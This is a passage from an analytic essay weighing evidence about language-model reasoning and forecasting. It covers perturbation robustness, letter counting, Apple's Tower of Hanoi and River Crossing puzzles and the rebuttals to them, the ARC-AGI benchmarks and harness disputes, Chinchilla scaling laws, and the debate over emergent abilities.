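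The leading models aren't all equally robust, though. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% on questions about what short programs do when they run. When the programs were altered, it fell by 19.52 on the study's robustness measure, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro held steady. A nearly perfect score on the original questions evidently didn't guarantee a good score on close variants.

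### Counting the Rs in strawberry

The best-known failure of this kind is that leading models used to miscount the Rs in "strawberry", and people shared their wrong answers widely. Models take in text as tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words, so they don't process the letters directly. The mistake is fair evidence that a model counts letters badly, but letter counting is an odd way to test reasoning.

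Models did poorly on such tasks with many words, not just the famous one. They averaged 50.33% on the letter tasks in *CharBench* (2025), where GPT-4o scored highest at 70.73%. Counting a letter was the easiest task, and finding its position in a word was harder. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models still scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

By November 2025 the most advanced models could correctly answer how many Rs are in "strawberry", according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). Gemini still got it wrong when the word was misspelled with an extra R and a parenthesis was added. The paper also presents evidence that companies had trained recent models on the question. Its examples come from deliberate attempts to make the models fail, so they don't show how often the models fail in general. Training a model on a famous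 failure can remove that failure without improving the underlying ability, so a fair retest should use words that weren't part of that training.

Models also get uneven results on trick questions about common sense. In *BrainBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73% on questions with an unstated physical constraint, while GPT-4o mini scored zero. On questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-4o mini scored 73%, while the much newer GPT-5.4 scored only 47% with its reasoning mode on. These scores are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few answers, so the older model may have done better by chance.

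### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Apple researchers moved from word problems to puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They wanted tasks that they could make harder one step at a time, with rules simple enough to state in full. They tested reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They also compared the Claude and DeepSeek models with versions that did not write out long workings. Each model generally got 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move.

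There were four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, with a third peg to help, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
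- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks to match a target.

Tower of Hanoi became the center of the argument because its solutions get longer quickly as disks are added. To move n disks, the player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and put the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

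On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to around zero, and for Tower of Hanoi the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also produced less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current reasoning models may face fundamental barriers.

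The failures also didn't correspond to the length of the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this may be because River Crossing examples are scarcer on the web.

Newspapers covered the paper, and some critics treated it as proof that reasoning models can't reason. Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote.

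Lawsen's best point was that Apple's River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, because the boat held only three people. The models had been given zero for not solving it. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases, saying that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at that size, which understates the problem. They point out that their models were already failing at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved.

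Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution takes 10(2ⁿ − 1) tokens, so twelve disks (40,950 tokens) fit within the 64,000-token limit and thirteen (81,910) do not. But the models collapsed at around eight disks, where a solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. He quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

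Shojaee and colleagues reply that, with eight disks, the first illegal or mistaken move came at around move 40 of 255. If a model were only shortening its answer to save space, the moves it did list should still be correct. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports no cut-off answers in its own runs with up to eight disks.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did very well, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models could produce the method, though perhaps not discover it, since Tower of Hanoi programs are standard exercises and probably appear in the training data. Apple also found that giving models the algorithm didn't help. Together, these results suggest that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure without a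 slip, which is a real weakness but a narrower one than being unable to reason.

### What later runs of the puzzles found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, and the model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

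Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got very different River Crossing results from Apple's. When they used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That puzzle needs only a simple routine, because an actor is always safe beside their own agent. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and repeating this moves everyone in 197 crossings. The smaller puzzles are more informative. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two, and those puzzles should include the three-pair one on which Apple's models failed. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Apple tested different models, so its result may have been correct for them, but it was a poor basis for claims about reasoning models in general.

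Small errors can explain much of the Tower of Hanoi collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. It would solve 0.995³¹, or 86%, of five-disk puzzles, but only 28% of eight-disk puzzles and fewer than 1% of ten-disk puzzles. (The same arithmetic matters for METR's time horizon, which depends on the success rate required.) *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested models on disks labeled in random order, so that a memorized solution wouldn't work, and found a decline consistent with small random errors building up.

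A constant error rate can't fully explain the failures, because Claude made its first mistake sooner with twelve disks than with ten. Shojaee and colleagues also turned off the random choice of words in DeepSeek-R1, and it still collapsed at eight disks. Whatever the source of the errors, other software can catch them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system prompted a model for one move at a time, threw out suspicious responses, and took votes until one answer was far enough ahead. People designed this process, so the result is little evidence of how well a model plans, but it does show that a model's collapse when working alone doesn't reliably predict what a system built around it can do.

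### One failure or the trend

If understanding grade-school math means getting every such problem right, then failing the kiwi problem shows that a model doesn't understand it. Most claims about ability are looser than that, though, and a person can be good at arithmetic and still make mistakes. To refute the looser claim, a skeptic has to show either that the failures are common or that they reveal a method that will go wrong elsewhere.

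A failure on an altered question is evidence about a model only if the question has an answer and the change didn't make it harder in some unnoticed way. Part of River Crossing had no answer, and GSM-Symbolic's larger numbers may have made its questions harder. The failure also has to recur when someone reruns the test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on rules with chains of exceptions, originally reported that GPT-5.4 got 7 of 11 cases right on a low reasoning setting. The model got all 11 right in a rerun, and the researchers withdrew the claim and attributed the earlier result to the test software.

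Mirzadeh and colleagues say that nobody would expect the scores of a student who understood the math to vary so much when only the names change, but they offer no results from students. Researchers can overestimate how well people do on tests. In *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023), 87 people averaged 70.1% on questions where the researchers had expected about 90%, and many had trouble with the math word problems. Those questions weren't altered, so we can't infer from the results how many people would subtract the small kiwis.

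*Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) describes a better comparison, in which 35 participants aged 13 to 18 attempted altered combinatorics problems and were scored by the same rules as the models. The different versions were spread evenly across five groups. The same could be done for the kiwi problem and for Tower of Hanoi, where a person writing out 255 moves without a board would probably make mistakes too.

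The opposing argument is that these failures fade with each generation while scores keep rising, so the remaining ones will probably fade too. GSM-NoOp results offer some support, since GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview, released a few months later, scored 77.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's resistance to distracting text fits the same pattern. But none of these studies does everything needed to establish a trend. That would require testing successive generations on the same alterations under the same conditions, with fresh wording so that companies can't train on the answers. It would also require counting new failures, such as GPT-5.2's trouble with altered programs.

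Selection distorts both arguments, because researchers look for questions that models get wrong and companies fix the failures that become famous. People also keep citing old results after the models tested are gone. For example, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey from June 2026, says that many state-of-the-art systems collapse under minor rewording, citing a 2024 study.

The narrower finding that a high score can hide odd mistakes has held up better than the broad conclusion that language models can't reason. To challenge a forecast, a skeptic needs a failure that persists as models improve. Questions with impossible premises look like a good candidate, because both the strongest and the weakest models Golsefid tested did badly on them. All four of her models are old by late-2026 standards, so the obvious next step is to test current models on the same questions.

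## ARC-AGI, a test designed by a skeptic

One way to find out whether a model has memorized the answers is to alter old questions. Another is to write new puzzles, as François Chollet did in 2019 while at Google. For years, language models scored close to zero on his test, ARC-AGI, and he took this as evidence that they couldn't adapt to anything new. AI systems have since scored above 90% on all three versions of the test, and people now argue about how they did it.

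### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet distinguishes having a skill from acquiring one. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and probably at learning other things too. A chess program may have the same skill only because its programmers put it there. Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers with unlimited data can "buy" any level of skill for a system without making it better at anything new.

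Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how far the test differed from the practice. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and spend an hour on an unfamiliar game. By this definition, the one that plays better afterwards is more intelligent. If they play equally well but one had already practiced thousands of similar games, the other is more intelligent. Chollet also wrote the definition as a formula, but his test is scored by the share of puzzles solved, not by that formula.

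To compare people and machines fairly, he wanted puzzles that depend only on what people know almost from birth. He relied on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology which holds that people start life with a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles therefore use no words, pictures of real things, or even arrows, since people have to learn what an arrow means.

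### Solving a grid puzzle

The original ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) has 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing one answer shouldn't help with the next. Chollet made most of the puzzles by hand, since developers might have reverse-engineered a program that generated them, and he kept 200 of them private.

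In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) discuss a puzzle with three-by-three grids. Each row of the starting grid has one gray square, and each row of the finished grid is a solid color. Suppose the gray squares in the first example are on the right, in the middle and on the left, from top to bottom, and the finished rows are green, yellow and red. In the second example, the top row has its gray square on the left and turns red. A rule that fits both examples is that the position of the gray square sets the row's color, with left for red, middle for yellow and right for green. The first example would also fit a rule that the top row always turns green, but the second rules that out. If the rows of a new grid have their gray squares on the left, on the left and in the middle, the answer is two red rows and then a yellow one, and a single wrong square makes the whole answer wrong.

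Models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a color. People see the colors.

### o3 and the first two versions

Chollet reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, the nonprofit he co-founded to run the tests, published the report. Programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier, so the puzzles resisted memorization better than brute force. Chollet attributed the language models' low scores to their storing millions of small procedures and fetching the one that fits the prompt, without being able to combine them into a new one.

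In December 2024 OpenAI's o3-preview, an early version of its o3 reasoning model, broke the pattern.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview | 75.7% | – | 6 attempts per puzzle, about $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | 87.5% | – | 1,024 attempts per puzzle, about $4,560 |
| April 2025 | o3, low setting | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
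| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
| 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | – | 24.0% | Limited computing power |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | ARC Prize's test |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 95.0% | OpenAI's own table |

(The o3-preview costs are estimates, which ARC Prize has revised since.)

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and said o3 had fixed the weakness he had described. He also said o3 wasn't artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy puzzles. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, and o3-preview cost far more than that even in its cheaper setting.

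OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and some people suspected that this training had inflated its score, as Chollet had warned could happen. His 2019 rules do allow test-takers to study those puzzles, and the puzzles used for scoring were different and not public. Still, ARC Prize never got to test a version without this training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

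The model that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. The missing practice is one possible reason, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several other differences. The released o3 was a different model, had less computing power to use on each question, and had been tuned for chat and other products. At its highest setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles.

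ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. The public version of o3 scored under 3%. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests. Claude Opus 5 passed 90% about sixteen months after the test's release.

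Alberto, in the July 2026 newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both versions at a negligible cost per puzzle. The complaint that such a score requires hugely expensive computing is therefore out of date. But cost per puzzle covers only the test itself, and Chollet's definition also counts earlier practice. A system trained on a very large number of similar puzzles could still have a low cost per puzzle.

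### Games without instructions

For the third version, ARC Prize replaced the grids with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes turn-based environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People who had never seen the games solved all of them. The best AI score at the March 2026 launch was 0.37%, and an April revision of the paper put it at 0.50%.

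These scores don't mean that the models could finish only one level in two hundred. The test rewards players who need few actions, and the formula for each level is

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the squaring is there to punish brute force, and that later levels carry more weight. The human standard at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is rather demanding. For all its harshness, the formula gets closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions did, because it counts how much experience of a game the player needs.

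Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July. Alberto had joked in early July that, if one extended the line on the chart "the way the AI guys like to do", the test would be saturated by the end of the year. Astra saturated the test in September, at least on one of its two scores.

### The dispute over the two harnesses

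ARC Prize originally gave every model the same minimal software and, with good reason, refused to count results from harnesses that people had built for the games. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the people who built the harness had done much of the reasoning for the model.

OpenAI objected instead to the official harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it was puzzled that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and added "compaction", which summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol then scored 38.3%, almost five times its official 7.8%. OpenAI's title says "tripled",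 so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. But he considered general settings fair if all of a company's customers can use them and the company reports the cost.

When Astra came out on September 3, ARC Prize tested it in two setups. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. The results below, for games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

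| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

(The costs are for the whole set of games. An extra-high setting, left out here, scored 59.3% and 98.4%.)

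OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test with a score of 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that with reasoning switched off in the adapter, Astra still beat its best Standard score by 34 points. TNW also admitted that its earlier coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though Sol had used the harsher harness.

The headline goes too far, however. The adapter contains no hints about the games. It lets the model keep what it has already worked out, as a person playing a new game would. The 99.9% reasonably measures how well Astra can play with its normal features on, and the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) makes the general point that changing what an agent sees or can do creates a different test, so comparisons have to hold both fixed. Astra also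 made a large improvement without the adapter, beating Sol by 55 points on the Standard harness.

A better harness may help older models too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 with the company's SDK, compared with its official 30.16%, but the vendor is reporting on its own product. EconoTimes reported in late October that Astra's official scores hadn't changed.

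### Better reasoning or targeted practice

ARC Prize thinks the recent models really do reason better. Its staff watched replays in which Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to plan. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to list, in order, changes to two colored mechanisms. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median player who had finished the level. That is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but Astra used about half as many actions on average.

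Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff had guessed that an AI might solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person. They found instead that once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. This counts against the idea that Astra won by trying everything.

Targeted training is harder to rule out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The company could have trained it on similar games without seeing the private ones, though nobody has shown that it did. Guanghan Ning found that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a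 game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning's results are consistent with practice on a type of game, but they come from one person's test and can't show what Anthropic trained on. The same suspicion applies to Astra, which came out even later. It is also hard to say when practice stops counting as reasoning. People who have played many video games are better at new ones, and we don't usually call that cheating. Under Chollet's definition, though, practice counts against Astra, and outsiders don't know how much practice it had.

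### Right answers from unintended rules

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, another independent skeptic, has studied whether models find the rule that a puzzle's designer had in mind. Her group at the Santa Fe Institute uses ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about ideas such as inside and outside. In 2023 GPT-4 was far behind people on these puzzles, and *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) concluded that a large gap in basic abstract reasoning remained. Two years later o3 scored about 77% on the puzzles, against 73% for people.

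So the group began asking models for their rules as well as their answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each color, and deleting the first two. This rule fit all the examples, but it relied on arbitrary number labels and produced the wrong answer on the new grid.

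About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, people's rate would have been about the same as o3's. People also saw pictures while the models saw digits, and this kind of shortcut is more likely with digits.

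The study also found the opposite problem, that a score alone can understate a model's understanding. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it solved only 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often understood the puzzle but produced the wrong grid.

*PotARCin*, from September 2026, is a tougher test of whether a model has learned a rule. For each puzzle, the model has to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make a new example, repair a broken one and work backwards from a finished grid. Five models from early 2026, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the normal way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

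Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five unrelated tests 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. More importantly, Beger and colleagues didn't give the five tests to people. They kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the normal way, so nobody knows whether ordinary people would beat 8%. The models also mostly ran on low reasoning settings.

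The group emphasizes the finding that models contradicted rules they had written down correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another question was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. A low figure is almost inevitable, since a wrong answer can hardly match a correct program. But the finding means that a model can describe a rule and then fail to apply it, at least when each question comes in a fresh conversation. Nobody has reported the same tests for Astra.

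### Whether the goalposts moved

Complaints about moving goalposts are older than ARC. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet replied in 2019 that no single skill proves a machine is intelligent, and that only learning across a broad range of new tasks would.

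Chollet's test has now had three versions, and each time AI did well he said that it wasn't AGI. The dates are some evidence that the new versions weren't just reactions to those results. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, well before o3, and ARC Prize announced a third version with a new, interactive format in the same post that reported o3's success. In 2019, Chollet had already listed the fixed question-and-answer format as a weakness and suggested letting test-takers experiment and scoring them by how much feedback they needed. He also wanted tests built on games that the developers didn't know. ARC-AGI-3 is close to what he described, and ARC Prize said at the test's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

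He initially claimed more for the first version, however. He suggested that a system with human-level scores on ARC could learn, from a few demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally take humanlike intelligence. He called this "highly speculative" and expected progress on the test to prove it right or wrong. He also said that ARC's validity was unproven and that researchers should check whether high-scoring systems were useful elsewhere. Now that several models score over 90%, checking this would test his idea better than another set of puzzles would. Without that check, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns, the benchmark may measure only aptitude for one type of puzzle.

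Chollet's current standard also makes it easy to argue that AI falls short of AGI. In 2024 he wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. Tasks chosen to fit that description will start with low AI scores, so a low score alone is weak evidence about AI in general. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI can innovate in an open-ended way and improve itself. Most people can't do either easily. If the next version tests those abilities, it will drop the comparison with ordinary people that made the series interesting, and the charge of moving the goalposts will be fair.

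How long each version lasted is more useful to a forecaster than whether passing it counts as AGI. The first lasted about five years, until o3. Scores on the second rose from almost nothing to 90% in about sixteen months, and the third lasted less than six months. Part of the acceleration may come from extra effort, because AI companies now routinely report ARC scores when they launch a model and have good reason to prepare for the test.

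## Scaling curves and the dispute over emergent abilities

Safety researchers also rely on a trend that doesn't depend on ARC or any other benchmark. Language models trained with more computing power are better at predicting text, and a simple formula describes the improvement well. People disagree about how well this trend predicts what a model will be able to do.

### What a scaling law predicts

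Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and training loss measures how badly they predict it. If a model gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.30 for 10%. Researchers average this loss over a huge amount of text.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from a model's size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the best-known one. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and fitted

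L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always guess the next word.
- A and α set how much loss the model's limited size adds, and how fast that shrinks as the model grows.
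- B and β do the same for the limited amount of text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They give the following results for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
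| Loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals.)

Gopher was too big for the amount of text it had learned from, so Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would do better. To check, they trained Chinchilla with roughly the same computing power as Gopher, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task.

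An earlier scaling law, from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, had led the field to favor larger models over more training text. For a computing budget ten times as large, it recommended a model 5.5 times as big and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both by about 3.2 times. They attribute the difference partly to the earlier team's use of the same schedule for lowering the learning rate in every run, regardless of length. A scaling curve can evidently fit its data well and still lead developers to waste money.

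DeepMind's own constants were slightly wrong too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colors in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again for Epoch AI. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. DeepMind had rounded its exponents too much, and its fitting software had stopped early, as a lead author confirmed. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, which matches what DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The corrected fit still predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, but by 0.026 instead of 0.057.

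The corrected constants also give a rough estimate of how much computing power further progress requires. If developers balance model size and training text, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^−0.18, where C is the computing power. Ten times the computing power therefore removes about a third of the avoidable loss.

### How far the formula can be trusted

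The claim that loss falls predictably has a lot of support. By 2022 the curves already covered more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of over ten million. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula explains over 99% of the variation in loss in two large sets of training runs. But in one set, the formula's errors were about three times as large for predictions far outside the fitted range, which are the predictions forecasters need.

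The formula has no term for useful abilities, so the claim that they follow from lower loss is a separate one. Its advice on training is also narrower than people sometimes assume. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Companies often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

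Chinchilla illustrates the gap between loss and ability. By DeepMind's loss formula, its typical probability for the correct token was about 14.4%, only slightly higher than Gopher's 13.6%. But Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Nobody could have calculated Chinchilla's score from the formula, and competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later.

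### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Some abilities didn't seem to follow the smooth curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of short sums, but the 13-billion-parameter version did much better. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better.

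Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, a much bigger model of broadly the same design, later scored above chance. People who trust scaling can fairly cite this as a failure that looked fundamental but went away with more computing power.

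Size wasn't the only factor, though. BIG-Bench is a collection of over 200 tests, and a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 of them where GPT-3 and another Google model had not, despite being about two to three times as large. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may have helped.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "emergent". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists other meanings that Rogers and Luccioni found in the literature, such as a property that a model shows without being explicitly trained for it. An ability could be emergent in that sense without any sudden jump. Safety researchers worry about the jumps because, if abilities appear without warning, a developer could train a dangerous model before anyone knew to test for the danger.

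### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p⁵⁰, and the expected number of wrong tokens is 50(1 − p).

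| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.0 | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | 3.5 | 2.7% |
| 0.96 | 2.0 | 13.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then shoots up. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of getting none right and appearing to lack the ability entirely. (Errors aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the same pattern turned up in their experiments.)

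They tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, over 92% of the previously identified jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. That figure partly depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those rules, so their test on Google's LaMDA is more convincing. When they rescored its multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

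Schaeffer and colleagues also produced new jumps on purpose. When they scored a small image-reconstruction network on an all-or-nothing basis, it seemed to acquire the ability suddenly as it grew.

### Who found this reassuring

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence of bigger models in which "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This is good news for people who had feared that an ability could appear without warning, because a developer who tracks partial progress should be able to anticipate it.

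Others weren't reassured, and I think they have a good case. The last column of the table is often the one that matters outside the test. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a victim of a cyberattack cares whether the whole attack worked. Going from 0.5% to 60% is a large practical change even if a better measure would have shown gradual improvement. That improvement is also a useful warning only if someone thought of the right task and measured partial progress on it beforehand.

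The critique also leaves some jumps unexplained. Wei and colleagues had already considered it in 2022, noting that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual gains in long answers. They measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even while the ordinary scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't use it to predict when the scores would rise. They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, where errors can't build up over a long answer, though the Brier score result weakens that objection.

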